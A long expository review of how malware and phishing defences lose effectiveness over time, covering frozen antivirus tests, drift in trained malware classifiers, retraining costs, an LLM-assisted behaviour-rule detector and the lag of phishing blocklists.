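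Some of the variation is unrelated to evasion. Vitale and colleagues found that 3.6% of the files in their original collection were incomplete, which they attribute to collection errors such as missing network packets. In the Spybot family, 80 samples were fragments of one file, cut off at different points. Each fragment has its own hash, so anyone counting unique hashes would count them as 80 different pieces of malware.

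The number of unique files also exaggerates the number of different programs. In the 2014 data, 20 families accounted for about 70% of malware activity. Verizon concluded that "signatures alone are dead" but added that antivirus products were still quarantining malware every day.

### What the copies have in common

How long a broader rule lasts depends on how much the copies share. Vitale and colleagues studied 66,160 Windows programs from 743 families. They divided each file into 12 parts, such as the headers, the code and any data appended to the end, and compared each part across every pair of samples in a family. They counted a part as common to the family if it was identical in at least 75% of the pairs.

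In 454 families, no part met this standard. But a part counts as different even if only one byte has changed, so a signature might still find something to match in some of these families. When Vitale and colleagues used a fuzzy hash instead, only about 20 families had no common part. They considered that measure too lenient for small parts such as headers, where a few bytes can matter, so the number of families without usable common structure is probably between 20 and 454.

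Appended data was the most common source of variation. When Vitale and colleagues removed it from every file, 28% of the samples became identical to at least one other. A scanner that hashed only the rest of the file would have recognised those samples as copies. But only 12.8% of families varied for a single reason, so any one remedy of this kind would have limited effect. Packing alone did not explain the differences either, since it was about as common in the 454 families with no identical parts as in the others.

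Abuadbba and colleagues looked for common structure in more than four million Windows files submitted to VirusTotal. They collected three batches between March and June 2022 and a fourth in March and April 2023. For each feature of a file, they measured the repetition within a batch. If 100 files had 84 different hashes, for example, the repetition would be 16%. Repetition was 16–20% for hashes of the whole file, whether exact or fuzzy. It was 82–84% for import lists, which name the operating-system functions that a program calls, and 70–80% for the sections that hold a program's code and data.

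These percentages do not translate directly into recall, because VirusTotal's scanners classified between 34% and 42% of the files as benign, and innocent programs can share an import list if their developers used the same tools. Abuadbba and colleagues therefore examined some large groups that many scanners flagged as malicious. In one batch, 27,091 copies of a worm that spreads through USB drives had the same import list, although whole-file hashes linked only 3.7% of them.

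Three of the worm's code sections appeared, byte for byte, in all four batches, so a generic rule that matched any of them in spring 2022 would still have caught copies in spring 2023. Between the third and fourth batches, however, the number of files with the worm's import list fell from 34,068 to 1,979. The worm may have become less common, or its developers may have changed the list in newer copies. If the worm only became less common, a rule matching that list would have had far fewer hits but the same recall.

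### Ten days without updates

Antivirus products contain a great many rules of different kinds, and testing a frozen product measures their combined decay. Virus Bulletin, a British security publisher, began such tests in 2009. *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) describes the original design. Testers took the version of each product that its maker had submitted by a deadline and used it to scan malware from the three weeks before the deadline and the week after. Hawes expected detection to decline slightly over the first three weeks of samples and drop more sharply in the last. Trials broadly followed this pattern, but with many exceptions. Many products did worse on the oldest samples than on those from two weeks later, and Hawes warned readers not to put too much faith in one set of results.

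Virus Bulletin later changed to five-day periods. According to its *VB100 Methodology*, testers let a product connect to the internet and scanned samples from the previous ten days. They then disconnected it, which stopped its updates and its access to the cloud (the vendor's servers, which held newer rules and records of other users' files). Ten days later, they scanned the samples they had collected in the meantime. They never ran the malware, so rules based on behaviour could not detect it. The samples came from Virus Bulletin's own collection and an industry list, which together supplied 2,200 to 3,300 files on an average day.

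In June 2017, the frozen products still blocked about 60% of the older samples and 45% of those from ten days after the freeze (Virus Bulletin, 2017). The table shows Virus Bulletin's published results for seven products on one of the two Windows versions tested. The half-lives come from the last two periods.

| Product | 6–10 days before freeze | 1–5 days before | 1–5 days after | 6–10 days after | Half-life in days |
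|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | 90.1% | 85.0% | 60.4% | 30.4% | 5.0 |
| Panda Free | 73.1% | 61.5% | 39.0% | 22.1% | 6.1 |
| Bitdefender | 92.7% | 92.3% | 73.6% | 51.5% | 9.7 |
| G Data | 97.2% | 96.9% | 78.7% | 59.5% | 12.4 |
| TrustPort | 97.9% | 97.0% | 82.5% | 66.6% | 16.2 |
| Avast | 95.9% | 94.0% | 76.4% | 65.7% | 22.9 |
| PCKeeper | 96.0% | 94.3% | 75.9% | 67.2% | 28.7 |

For Bitdefender, the middle of the first period after the freeze is day 3 and the middle of the second is day 8. The rate of decay over those five days is

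λ = ln(73.58/51.48)/5 ≈ 0.071 per day,

which gives a half-life of 0.693/0.0714, or about 9.7 days. Extended back to the moment of the freeze, the same curve gives a recall of 91%. That is close to the 92.3% that Bitdefender actually caught just before the freeze, so an exponential curve fits these three periods fairly well. Extended forward, it gives 11% after a month. The test did not run that long, and the true figure would probably have been higher, because some of the product's patterns would have matched families that change little.

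A product's recall with updates was a poor predictor of how quickly that recall fell without them. Bitdefender and Avast caught nearly the same share of samples just before the freeze, but Avast's half-life was more than twice as long, possibly because Avast relied more on generic patterns and Bitdefender more on quick updates for individual files. The scores alone cannot confirm this, and the rules are secret.

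### How far to trust the ten-day figure

The most serious problem is that the malware differed between the two periods. In Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Comparative Review* (2017) for August, two months later, most products scored higher on samples from 6–10 days after the freeze than on those from the first five days. Virus Bulletin explained that the later malware was easier to detect. The same calculation would give these products a negative rate of decay. The June half-lives could be wrong by a similar amount in the other direction if the malware from the last five days was unusually hard to detect.

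The frozen products had no connection, so they could neither download new rules nor check an unfamiliar file with the vendor's servers. A user who stopped updates but stayed online would have lost less protection. However, AV-Comparatives doubted that the cloud helped much against new malware. In its 2014 test, some products that depended on the cloud still missed a number of the samples several weeks later, even with a connection. It said that cloud services mostly list files that someone has already identified, so they usually cannot judge a completely new one.

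The June test had far fewer independent measurements than products. Eight other products scored within half a percentage point of Bitdefender's 51.5% in the last period, almost certainly because they used its scanning engine under their own names. Their agreement shows that the test gave consistent results for one engine, but it is not evidence that eight other engines also had a half-life of ten days.

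The results were not entirely consistent. AVG's score rose from 60.7% to 62.8% between the two periods on one version of Windows, but fell from 76.6% to 65.7% on the other. The malware should have been the same on both versions, so the initial 60.7% was probably due to a fault in the test rather than to AVG's rules.

The way Virus Bulletin checked its samples may also have raised the scores. The testers scanned each file with several antivirus engines and used the consensus to decide whether it was malicious. They examined doubtful files by hand and discarded some. New malware that almost no engine recognised was therefore more likely to drop out of the test, and this would have happened most often in the final period.

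The ten-day half-life reflects evasion, new malware families and routine changes to old ones. It does not measure how quickly malware authors adapted because, as in any frozen test, they were facing updated products, not the frozen copies.

### One week's new malware in 2010 and 2014

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) similarly froze 20 products with their signatures of 10 February and tested them on 27,271 malicious files that had appeared between 11 and 18 February. The products caught between 11% and 63% of the files, with a median of 50%. The test covered only one period after the freeze, so its results do not give a half-life.

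Some of the higher-scoring products raised few false alarms. TrustPort and Panda both caught 63% of the new malware, but in a related test TrustPort flagged 9 innocent files and Panda flagged 47. Bitdefender and K7 both caught 50%, but Bitdefender raised 3 false alarms and K7 raised 193. A wide enough rule will catch more new malware, but rules can clearly generalise well without raising many false alarms.

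The testers also found it difficult to tell which malware was new. They used the vendors' own records to choose files that had not appeared before the freeze, and found that some vendors had seen certain malware months or even years before other vendors recorded it. A file that a vendor had already seen would not have tested how well that vendor's old rules cope with new malware.

In March 2014 the results were much better, between 57% and 98%. Bitdefender's score was 98%, compared with 50% four years earlier. It would be wrong to conclude that frozen products had come to last twice as long, because AV-Comparatives had changed the test in several ways:

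| | February 2010 | March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 20 | 13 |
| Samples | 27,271 | 1,200 |
| Selection | Prevalent new files | Very prevalent new files, one for each variant |
| Samples run if the scan missed them | No | Yes |
| Credit if the product asked the user what to do | Not applicable | Half |
| Range of results | 11–63% | 57–98% |

The most important change was that testers ran any sample a product's scan had missed, so a behaviour rule could still stop it. The published scores combine both kinds of detection, and the share from behaviour rules is unknown. Using one file for each variant also matters. If 1,000 files in the 2010 set were copies of one program, a single good or bad rule could have moved a product's score by nearly four percentage points, whereas in 2014 the program would have counted once.

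The half credit raised some products' scores considerably. eScan blocked 851 of the 1,200 samples by itself and left the user to decide on another 348, so it scored 85% with the credit and would have scored 71% without it. Participation was also voluntary, so vendors who expected a poor result could stay out. The 2014 test is good evidence that a frozen product with behaviour rules can stop most common new malware for a short time. It is still unknown how much longer behaviour rules last than file signatures, because the testers did not repeat the test after a longer freeze.

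### The wait for a new signature

Even a fully updated product has no specific rule for malware that its vendor has not yet examined. Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008), in *CloudAV*, measured this lag with 7,220 samples that a security company had collected over the year to November 2007. They updated ten antivirus engines the day after the collection ended and compared detection rates for samples of different ages. They also calculated what the ten engines would have caught together.

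| Samples collected in the last | One engine (average) | Ten engines together |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 82% | 98% |
| 3 months | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| Month | 63.1% | 95.0% |
| Week | 59.6% | 94.4% |
| Day | 52% | 88% |

The average engine missed nearly half of the newest malware but less than a fifth of the whole year's. The last row is less reliable than the others because the collection grew by only about 20 samples a day. The comparison also does not follow the same samples over time. Malware from late 2007 may have been harder to detect than malware from the previous winter. If so, part of the difference would have remained however long vendors had to catch up.

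Using several engines greatly reduced the gap. The engines often missed different files, so when one missed a file, another vendor usually had a specific or generic rule that caught it. These figures cover only malware, so they don't measure false alarms, which also add up when one engine's alarm is enough to block a file. When Oberheide and colleagues tried the system on a university network, several engines flagged PsExec, a legitimate administration tool that attackers also use.

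Oberheide and colleagues ran a year's archive of McAfee's weekly signature files on the same samples. On average, McAfee first detected a sample 48 days after it was collected. This figure covers only one vendor and the 5,147 samples it detected by the end of the year. The other 2,073, or 29%, had gone up to a year without a signature, so the true average was longer. However, McAfee's final signatures already caught 54% of the last week's samples. Some very late detections probably raised the average, with a typical detected sample caught in much less than 48 days.

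Writing the signature can account for only a small part of such a delay. The analyst who covered 24 families in two weeks spent less than half a working day on each. Most of the lag presumably came from obtaining a sample, recognising that it was malicious and finding time to deal with it. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a measure of this delay for public YARA rules, the mean time from the public disclosure of a malware family to the first rule. This interval starts later than the one Oberheide and colleagues measured, because malware can circulate for some time before anyone publishes a report on it.

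By 2017 the lag for updated products seems to have been much shorter. Bitdefender caught 92.7% of the samples from 6–10 days before the freeze and 92.3% of those from the last five days before it. Virus Bulletin put detection of even the newest malware at 80% or more. The choice of samples may explain part of the change, because the 2007 samples came from one security company's traps, while some of the 2017 samples came from the industry list, which vendors may already have seen. A shorter lag would also help explain why freezing a product reduced detection so much, since a vendor that can add a rule within a day or two has less need for rules that will still work a week later.

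### Offline and online detection in 2025 and 2026

Current tests no longer freeze products in this way, but they separate the rules on a user's computer from those in the cloud. In its *Malware Protection Test* (2025) and *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives scanned about 10,000 recent malicious files with each product, first offline and then online. It then ran any files the scans had missed, still online.

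| | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 19 | 20 |
| Average detection offline | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Lowest detection offline | 67.6% | 56.1% |
| Average detection online | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Average protection after running missed samples | 99.92% | 99.79% |
| Average false alarms | 23 | 14 |

These results do not measure decay, because the products had their latest updates. The testers had also stopped collecting samples about a month earlier, so vendors had had at least that long to write rules. Even so, the average product without a connection missed about 9% of the malware in March 2026. The slight fall in detection since September does not show that products got worse, because AV-Comparatives had begun to remove some samples that every product detected, starting with the oldest.

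The averages also somewhat overstate the industry's performance. Half of the 20 products in the 2026 test used an engine from Bitdefender, Avira or Avast, and all ten did well. If each engine counts only once, the average offline rate falls from 91.2% to about 88%.

Products varied widely in how much they relied on the cloud. Bitdefender's scans caught 97.6% of the samples with or without a connection. McAfee's caught 86.1% offline and 99.2% online, while Panda's caught 56.1% offline and 88.2% online. If Bitdefender depended as little on the cloud in 2017, the loss of its connection explains little of its decline in the frozen test, and the ten-day half-life mainly reflects the lack of new signatures. This inference is far from certain, because the product had nine years to change and the cloud probably matters most for malware that is only hours or days old.

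Once the malware that online scans missed in 2026 started to run, the average product stopped more than 90% of it. Behaviour rules account for some of this, but the products could also query the cloud at this stage.

AV-Comparatives says that keeping part of the protection in the cloud prevents malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules. Malware authors cannot copy these rules and study them, but they can still test files against a connected product and see which ones get through, much as spammers seem to have done with AOL's secret filter. The vendor has a chance to notice this testing, because each unfamiliar file may leave a record on its servers. AV-Comparatives gives no figure for how much time the secrecy gains.

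## Malware classifiers trained once and tested on later years

Many antivirus products also contain trained classifiers, which can recognise malware that no analyst has written a rule for. Researchers have frozen such classifiers and tested them on malware from later months and years. The classifiers' recall usually falls over months, whereas the frozen antivirus products of 2017 lost half of their recall in days or weeks. How much recall falls in a test depends heavily on the test's design, and one common design hides the fall.

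To build a classifier, a developer collects files already labelled as malicious or legitimate, and a training algorithm works out how strongly each feature points to malware. Drebin, an Android detector that researchers often use as a benchmark, checks an app for hundreds of thousands of features, such as the permissions it requests, the web addresses in its code and the system functions it calls. Let x_j be 1 if the app has feature j and 0 if it does not. The app's score is

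f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the algorithm has chosen the weights w and the constant b. Drebin flags the app if f(x) ≥ 0.

A classifier seemed likely to last longer than a signature because altering one feature usually changes its score only a little. A new malware family that behaves like older ones may also score above zero the first time anyone sees it.

Published results were very good. Most studies report the F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged items that really are malicious:

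F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% give an F1 score of 0.72. Published F1 scores for some Android detectors had been as high as 0.99.

### Tests on mixed dates

Many of these scores come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers shuffle their collection, divide it into ten parts, and test on each part after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so the shuffled training data probably includes at least one sample of every family, but a classifier in real use has no samples of families that first appear after it was trained.

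*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much difference this makes, using 129,728 Android apps dated 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive. It counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as legitimate if none did, and excluded apps flagged by one to three.

"TESSERACT: Eliminating Experimental Bias in Malware Classification across Space and Time" sets three conditions for a realistic test. First, every training app must be older than every test app. Second, the malware and legitimate apps in each test period must date from the same time. Otherwise a classifier can tell them apart by age, for instance because newer legitimate apps use system functions that did not exist when the malware was written. Third, the share of malware in the test must match its share in real use. The paper puts that share at about 10% for Android,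 based on estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

The table gives F1 scores for Drebin and for MaMaDroid, a detector that models which system functions call which others. In the last row, the training apps are from 2014 and the test apps are from 2015 and 2016. Malware makes up the same share of the training and test apps.

| Test design | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
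|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed dates | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Malware and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Date order | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When 90% of the apps are malware, both detectors seem to last for years, but a classifier that flagged every app would do about as well. It would have 100% recall and 90% precision, for an F1 of 0.95. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a collection that was 86% malware.

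### Area under time

To compare classifiers that decline at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the area under the monthly performance curve, or AUT (area under time). If f(k) is the F1 score in month k of N, then

AUT(F1, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1.

Suppose F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.65. A classifier that scored 0.65 every month would have the same AUT. AUT therefore measures how well a classifier does over the whole period, but not how quickly it decays.

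Over the 24 test months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep neural network that used Drebin's features. Drebin did better than the network for the first few months and worse after that. Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 legitimate ones, although there were about nine times as many legitimate apps.

*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Drebin test on the same apps and reported Drebin's recall by month. Recall was 76.4% at the start, 28.8% in the sixteenth month and 45.3% in the twenty-first. The first two figures give a half-life of about 11 months, while the first and last give about 27, so no single half-life describes this curve well.

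An extended study under the same title, by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), covered 259,230 apps and continued the test to the end of 2018. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 on mixed dates to 0.47 in date order, and the neural network's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The neural network had been the most durable detector in the first study, but here it was less durable than Drebin. The longer test may explain the change, because Kan and colleagues found that reducing the data to the 10,000 most important features made little difference. They also tested classifiers for Windows malware and malicious PDF files, and found less drift there than on Android.

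### Classifiers from 2014 on malware up to 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran the longest test. For *LAMDA*, they assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which the archive had no usable entries. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year as a baseline test. The "near" test covers 2016 and 2017, and the "far" test covers 2018 to 2025. F1 scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

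| Classifier | F1, baseline | F1, near | F1, far | False positives, baseline | False positives, near | False positives, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 97.49 | 59.48 | 47.24 | 2.69% | 1.85% | 1.30% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 97.05 | 55.84 | 42.75 | 2.96% | 2.14% | 1.69% |
| Neural network | 97.21 | 56.57 | 47.59 | 2.58% | 3.98% | 1.14% |
| Linear model | 94.98 | 52.91 | 41.86 | 4.09% | 4.71% | 1.27% |

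LightGBM missed 1.7% of the malware in the baseline test, 50.5% in the near test and 64.1% in the far test. Its false positive rate stayed low throughout, probably because legitimate apps changed less, as Haque and colleagues suggest. A company that judged such a classifier by complaints about false alarms would not notice that it was missing most of the malware.

The decline slowed over time. LightGBM's recall halved in roughly three years. If it had kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would have averaged less than 20% in the far test. It averaged 36%, so some malware must have kept features that the classifier had learned in 2014.

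F1 also varied widely from year to year, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering in 2019–2022 and dropping again between 2023 and 2024. The mix of apps may explain part of this. Haque and colleagues wanted half of each year's apps to be malware, but could not find enough for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025. A smaller share of malware lowers F1 but does not affect the miss rate, so the overall fall is real.

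The decay was much milder in an older collection of apps. Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM on apps from 2012. Its F1 fell from 86.0 in 2013 to 66.8 in 2014, but it fell no further and was 68.2 over 2015–2018.

### A hundred features

Angioni and colleagues looked for the features responsible for Drebin's decline. Let w_j be the weight of feature j, and m_j the monthly change in the share of malware that has it. Then

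δ_j = w_j · m_j

is the feature's contribution to the monthly change in the average malware score. Over the test period that average sank steadily, and after ten months it was below zero, which meant that Drebin judged the average malicious app to be legitimate. The average score of legitimate apps hardly moved. Of 465,608 features, about 100 accounted for most of the decline.

One of them was the address www.google.com, which had a weight of −0.437 because the classifier associated it with legitimate apps. The share of malware containing it was growing by 4.9 percentage points a month, which lowered the average malware score by 0.437 × 0.0488 ≈ 0.021 a month. A request to be notified when the user unlocks the phone had almost the same effect, because it had a weight of +0.803 and was disappearing from malware.

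Angioni and colleagues conclude that malware authors were adding innocent features and dropping incriminating ones, though they concede that more study is needed to show why these features cause the decay. Many of the features they list could have changed for reasons unrelated to detection. The list includes Facebook and YouTube addresses, components of advertising software, and DES, an old cipher that programmers in general were abandoning. Three of the ten disappearing features they list are components with nearly identical names, such as "com_feiwoone_coverscreen_SA" and "com_feiwothree_coverscreen_SA". Someone was apparently renaming one piece of code, either to avoid a detector or in routine updates. The trends also come from the 2014 training data, so they began before this classifier existed.

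Angioni and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a cap on the weights of the 100 features that decay fastest. With a tight cap, recall started below 70% instead of at 76.4%, evidently because these features are useful before they decay. Recall then stayed mostly between 50% and 60%, but fell to 35.8% by the twenty-second month.

### Evasion or ordinary change

Changes in a classifier's decision rules may also reveal drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* tested this on the six largest families in a recent collection of Windows malware. It trained a small decision tree on each two-month period, wrote the tree out as rules, and measured how far the rules' reliance on each feature had shifted since the previous period. For trees that told two families apart, the best measure of change in the rules had an average correlation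 of 0.42 with the change in accuracy in the next period, but this ranged from 0.09 to 0.81 between families. For trees that separated a family from legitimate software, which is what a defender needs, correlations averaged about 0.2 in magnitude, and some were positive while others were negative.

With two-week periods, the best average was 0.11, which suggests that the changes build up over months. The study cannot show what caused these changes. It treats a fall in accuracy as a sign of drift on the grounds that malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, but it does not test whether they did so.

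Data in *Trident* separate the effect of new malware families from that of changes in old ones. Its comparison classifier used features of the file and learned from Windows malware collected up to September 2019. In October 2019 it missed 3.6% of malware from families it had trained on and 50.3% from new families. In September 2020 those rates were 15.3% and 27.0%, and new families had grown from 3.4% to 15.1% of the malware. The overall miss rate rose from 5.2% to 17.1%, and familiar families account for about four fifths of the increase. The developers of that malware had changed something, whether to evade detection or in routine updates.

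No study here measures how much of the decay came from evasion and how much from ordinary change. Misses rose while false positives stayed level, which either evasion or a turnover of malware families would produce. Only ten of the 1,380 families in LAMDA appear in every year up to 2024. Drebin's recall rose again after the sixteenth month, and LAMDA's classifiers improved after 2018. These recoveries are harder to explain by evasion, because malware authors who had learned to avoid a detector would have little reason to go back to features it recognised.

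These frozen classifiers were used only in research, so any evasion was aimed at other detectors. Ordinary change, including the arrival of new malware families, could explain much of the decline in performance, but the data do not rule out a large contribution from evasion. A deployed classifier would probably decay faster if attackers could test their programs against it.

### The cost of keeping a classifier current

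Regular retraining is the obvious remedy, but someone has to label the new samples. Pendlebury and colleagues compared how much work several approaches required over the 24 test months. In active learning, experts label only a small share of each month's apps, in this case those the classifier was least certain about. With rejection, the classifier leaves apps it is uncertain about unclassified, and people check them.

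| Approach | Apps to label | Apps set aside (Drebin / MaMaDroid) | AUT, Drebin | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.717 | 0.280 |
| Active learning, 1% | 709 | 0 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| Active learning, 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| Active learning, 25% | 17,989 | 0 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| Monthly retraining on everything | 71,988 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

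Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day. At that rate, labeling for full retraining would take 900 working days over the two years, and labeling 1% of the samples through active learning would take about nine. For Drebin, the 1% was enough to recover more than half of the performance that full retraining recovered, and labeling more than 25% brought almost no further gain. Even with full retraining, Drebin scored 0.82, below its 0.91 on mixed dates, so a model that was never more than about a month old still did worse than one whose training data included samples newer than those it was tested on.

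Rejection needs no labels for training, but people still have to examine the apps it sets aside. For Drebin, rejection set aside more than 14 times as many apps as people had to label under 1% active learning, and the results were nearly the same. For MaMaDroid, rejection made the score worse.

Increasing the share of malware in the original training data also makes the classifier more likely to flag apps as malware. This raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.53 without any new labels, but its false positives rose from 274 to 4,160.

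Defenders can also wait to retrain until they detect a change in the data. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tried this on five Android malware families, which they divided into batches of 50 samples in date order. A neural network trained only on the first batch had an average accuracy of 82.5%, and one retrained on every batch had 96.7%. When they retrained only after a clustering method detected drift, accuracy was 94.8%, and they trained 58% fewer models.

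These accuracies are probably higher than the models would achieve in real use. The task was to tell one malware family from another, not malware from legitimate apps. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned each model on its test samples, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Each retrained model learned from labelled samples in the same batch as its test samples, which assumes that experts can label new malware immediately. Their detectors don't need labels, but retraining does, so the only certain saving is in computing time.

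### Training on predicted malware

If changes in malware are partly predictable, a developer could train a detector on a prediction of next month's malware. Bošanský and colleagues give three reasons to expect such predictability: a family that is spreading now will probably still be spreading next month, malware authors copy successful techniques from one another, and they prefer small, easy changes that break a detector's patterns.

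Bošanský and colleagues tried two ways of producing such samples. The first, adversarial training, alters existing malware so that the classifier misses it, then adds the altered versions to the training data. In its simplest form, it changes every feature by a small fixed amount in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error. The second used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The networks learned how each malware family had changed between past periods and applied those changes to current samples. Both methods altered numerical descriptions of files, not working programs.

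Adversarial training made classifiers more robust to altered samples but did not predict real malware well, probably because it finds changes that would fool the classifier, whether or not any malware author would make them. The generative networks did better, raising recall by up to 10% in some cases on Avast's own data, but only slightly on a public collection. These gains are over a classifier that was already regularly retrained, so the method supplements retraining.

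Adversarial training has worked better against spam. Bošanský and colleagues cite a study in which an ordinary filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% over four years, while a filter trained to anticipate the spammer stayed above 95%.

### Behaviour rules written by a language model

*Trident* tries to avoid retraining by using features that are harder for malware authors to change. Its developers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro model write rules for detecting suspicious behaviour, based on reports of what 4,307 malicious Windows programs did in a sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious files. The model produced 13,998 rules. The developers kept the 8,648 that passed their quality checks, which included raising no false alarms on 7,006 legitimate programs, and then grouped similar rules.

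The system passes a file that no rule matches and flags one that matches more than six groups of rules. If a file matches one to six groups, the language model reads the sandbox report and decides. Letting the model judge every file would be impractical because, although it caught 96.2% of malware by itself, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of legitimate programs. The full Trident system combines the rules, the model's verdict and a conventional classifier by majority vote.

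All the detectors in this table learned from malware collected up to September 2019, and the figures are averages over the following year:

| Detector | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using file features | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| The same, retrained monthly with 1% new labels | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behaviour rules and language model | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 during the year, while Trident's was 0.975 at the start and end. Trident matched the benefit of monthly retraining that year without any new labels.

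Behaviour may not be the whole explanation, because Neurlux, a neural network trained on the same kind of sandbox reports, started slightly ahead of the rules but declined in the second half of the year. The developers think the general knowledge of the language model, Gemini, helped it avoid relying on coincidences in the training data. Gemini could also have learned about the malware of 2020 before the test, since its training data run to January 2025. That would break TESSERACT's condition on date order.

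To check whether the method depends on the model's memory of old malware, the developers had a closely related model write rules from malware first seen in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 other samples from that year, which is good evidence that it does not. But all of these samples came from the same year, so the test provides little evidence of how long the rules last.

Trident also has to run every file in a sandbox, which can take five minutes or more. Most of the malware its rules missed left very short reports, either because it crashed or probably because it detected the sandbox and did nothing suspicious. Malware authors already use sandbox evasion widely, and those whose malware was in the test had not yet had a reason to study Trident's rules.

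## Phishing blocklists: the race between listing and taking victims

Phishing sites imitate a bank, a shop or a mail provider to collect people's passwords. A phishing blocklist holds the addresses of known phishing sites, and a browser that uses the list shows a warning in place of any listed page. Each entry matches only one address, much as a file hash matches only one file, so it becomes useless once the attacker moves to another address. It can't recognise new threats as a malware classifier can. How many people an entry protects depends on the update lag and on how many victims the site takes during that lag.

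### From report to warning

Google's Safe Browsing list supplies the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes how Google compiled its phishing entries in 2009. Every day it collected about five million web addresses from spam sent to Gmail users and about a thousand reports from the public. A program first checked each address for signs of deception, such as a bank's name in front of an unrelated domain. An automated browser then loaded the page and recorded its contents and where it was hosted. A classifier used the results of both steps to calculate the probability that the page was phishing, and if it was high enough, the system published the address without human review. The false positive rate was well below 0.1%.

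Human review took much longer. At PhishTank, where volunteers check reported addresses by hand, the median wait was more than ten hours in March 2009 and more than fifty in June.

The entry then has to reach the browser. Until 2024, Chrome on its standard setting checked each address against a list on the user's device, which it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Google moved this check to its servers, so a new entry now takes effect almost at once (Google, 2024). According to the news site 9to5Google, the company expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts. The change does not shorten the earlier steps, because the server can only warn about sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe.

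The classifier that produces the blocklist entries stays effective much longer than the entries do. Whittaker and colleagues found that it still recognised more than 90% of phishing pages several weeks after training ended.

### Why attackers can abandon an address cheaply

Attackers usually build their sites from phishing kits, ready-made packages of pages and scripts that they can quickly copy to a new address. They don't have to send new emails if the links in the old ones go through a redirect, because they can change where the redirect leads. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 4% of the emails traced in a year of phishing against one large financial company linked directly to the phishing page. The others used a redirect. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign against Instagram users in which the attackers changed the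 destination nine times within 24 hours. Each address lasted about two and a half hours on average.

Some attackers give every victim a different URL, much as polymorphic malware gives every victim a different file. Eight of the 20 largest campaigns in Oest and colleagues' data created a separate path on the site for each visitor, so a blocklist entry for one visitor's exact path would not protect anyone else.

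A broader entry would last longer, and Google was already merging similar addresses into patterns in 2009. But eight of the 20 largest campaigns used hijacked legitimate websites and three used free hosting services, so blocking the whole domain would also have blocked innocent pages. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes an attempt to write rules that cover an entire campaign, starting from one address. In the median campaign, the rules covered every known address. The rules also found 77,391 other addresses, 80.5% of which were later flagged by at least one security engine. The developers think the rest were phishing sites that every engine missed, but they checked for false positives only on top-ranking websites, so some may have been legitimate.

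### Fresh phishing sites in 2008

Sheng and colleagues (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, ran an early test of how quickly blocklists respond. They took 191 phishing sites that were less than 30 minutes old and repeatedly checked them with eight browser toolbars, in two rounds, October and December 2008. At the first check, most of the toolbars caught less than 20% of the sites. Twelve hours later, each toolbar's blocklist included between 47% and 83% of them.

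Because 63% of the phishing campaigns in the sample lasted less than two hours, most of the blocklist entries that appeared during those twelve hours probably came too late to protect anyone. Two toolbars also used heuristics, which are general rules applied to the page itself, and they caught significantly more sites at the start. However, sites caught this way took a long time to reach the blocklists, so users of other tools gained little from the early detection.

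Google switched on its automatic classifier in November 2008, between the two rounds, so the combined results mix an older and a newer version of the blocklist that several of the toolbars used.

### Twenty-one hours from first victim to last

Oest and colleagues found a way to observe victims, which Sheng and colleagues had not done in their study of blocklists. Many phishing pages load logos or scripts from the servers of the company they imitate, or send victims to its real website afterwards. Each of these requests leaves a record in the company's logs, often with a cookie that identifies the customer. The researchers matched records from October 2018 to September 2019 with addresses that had appeared in phishing feeds. The records covered about 39% of the known phishing hosts that targeted the company.

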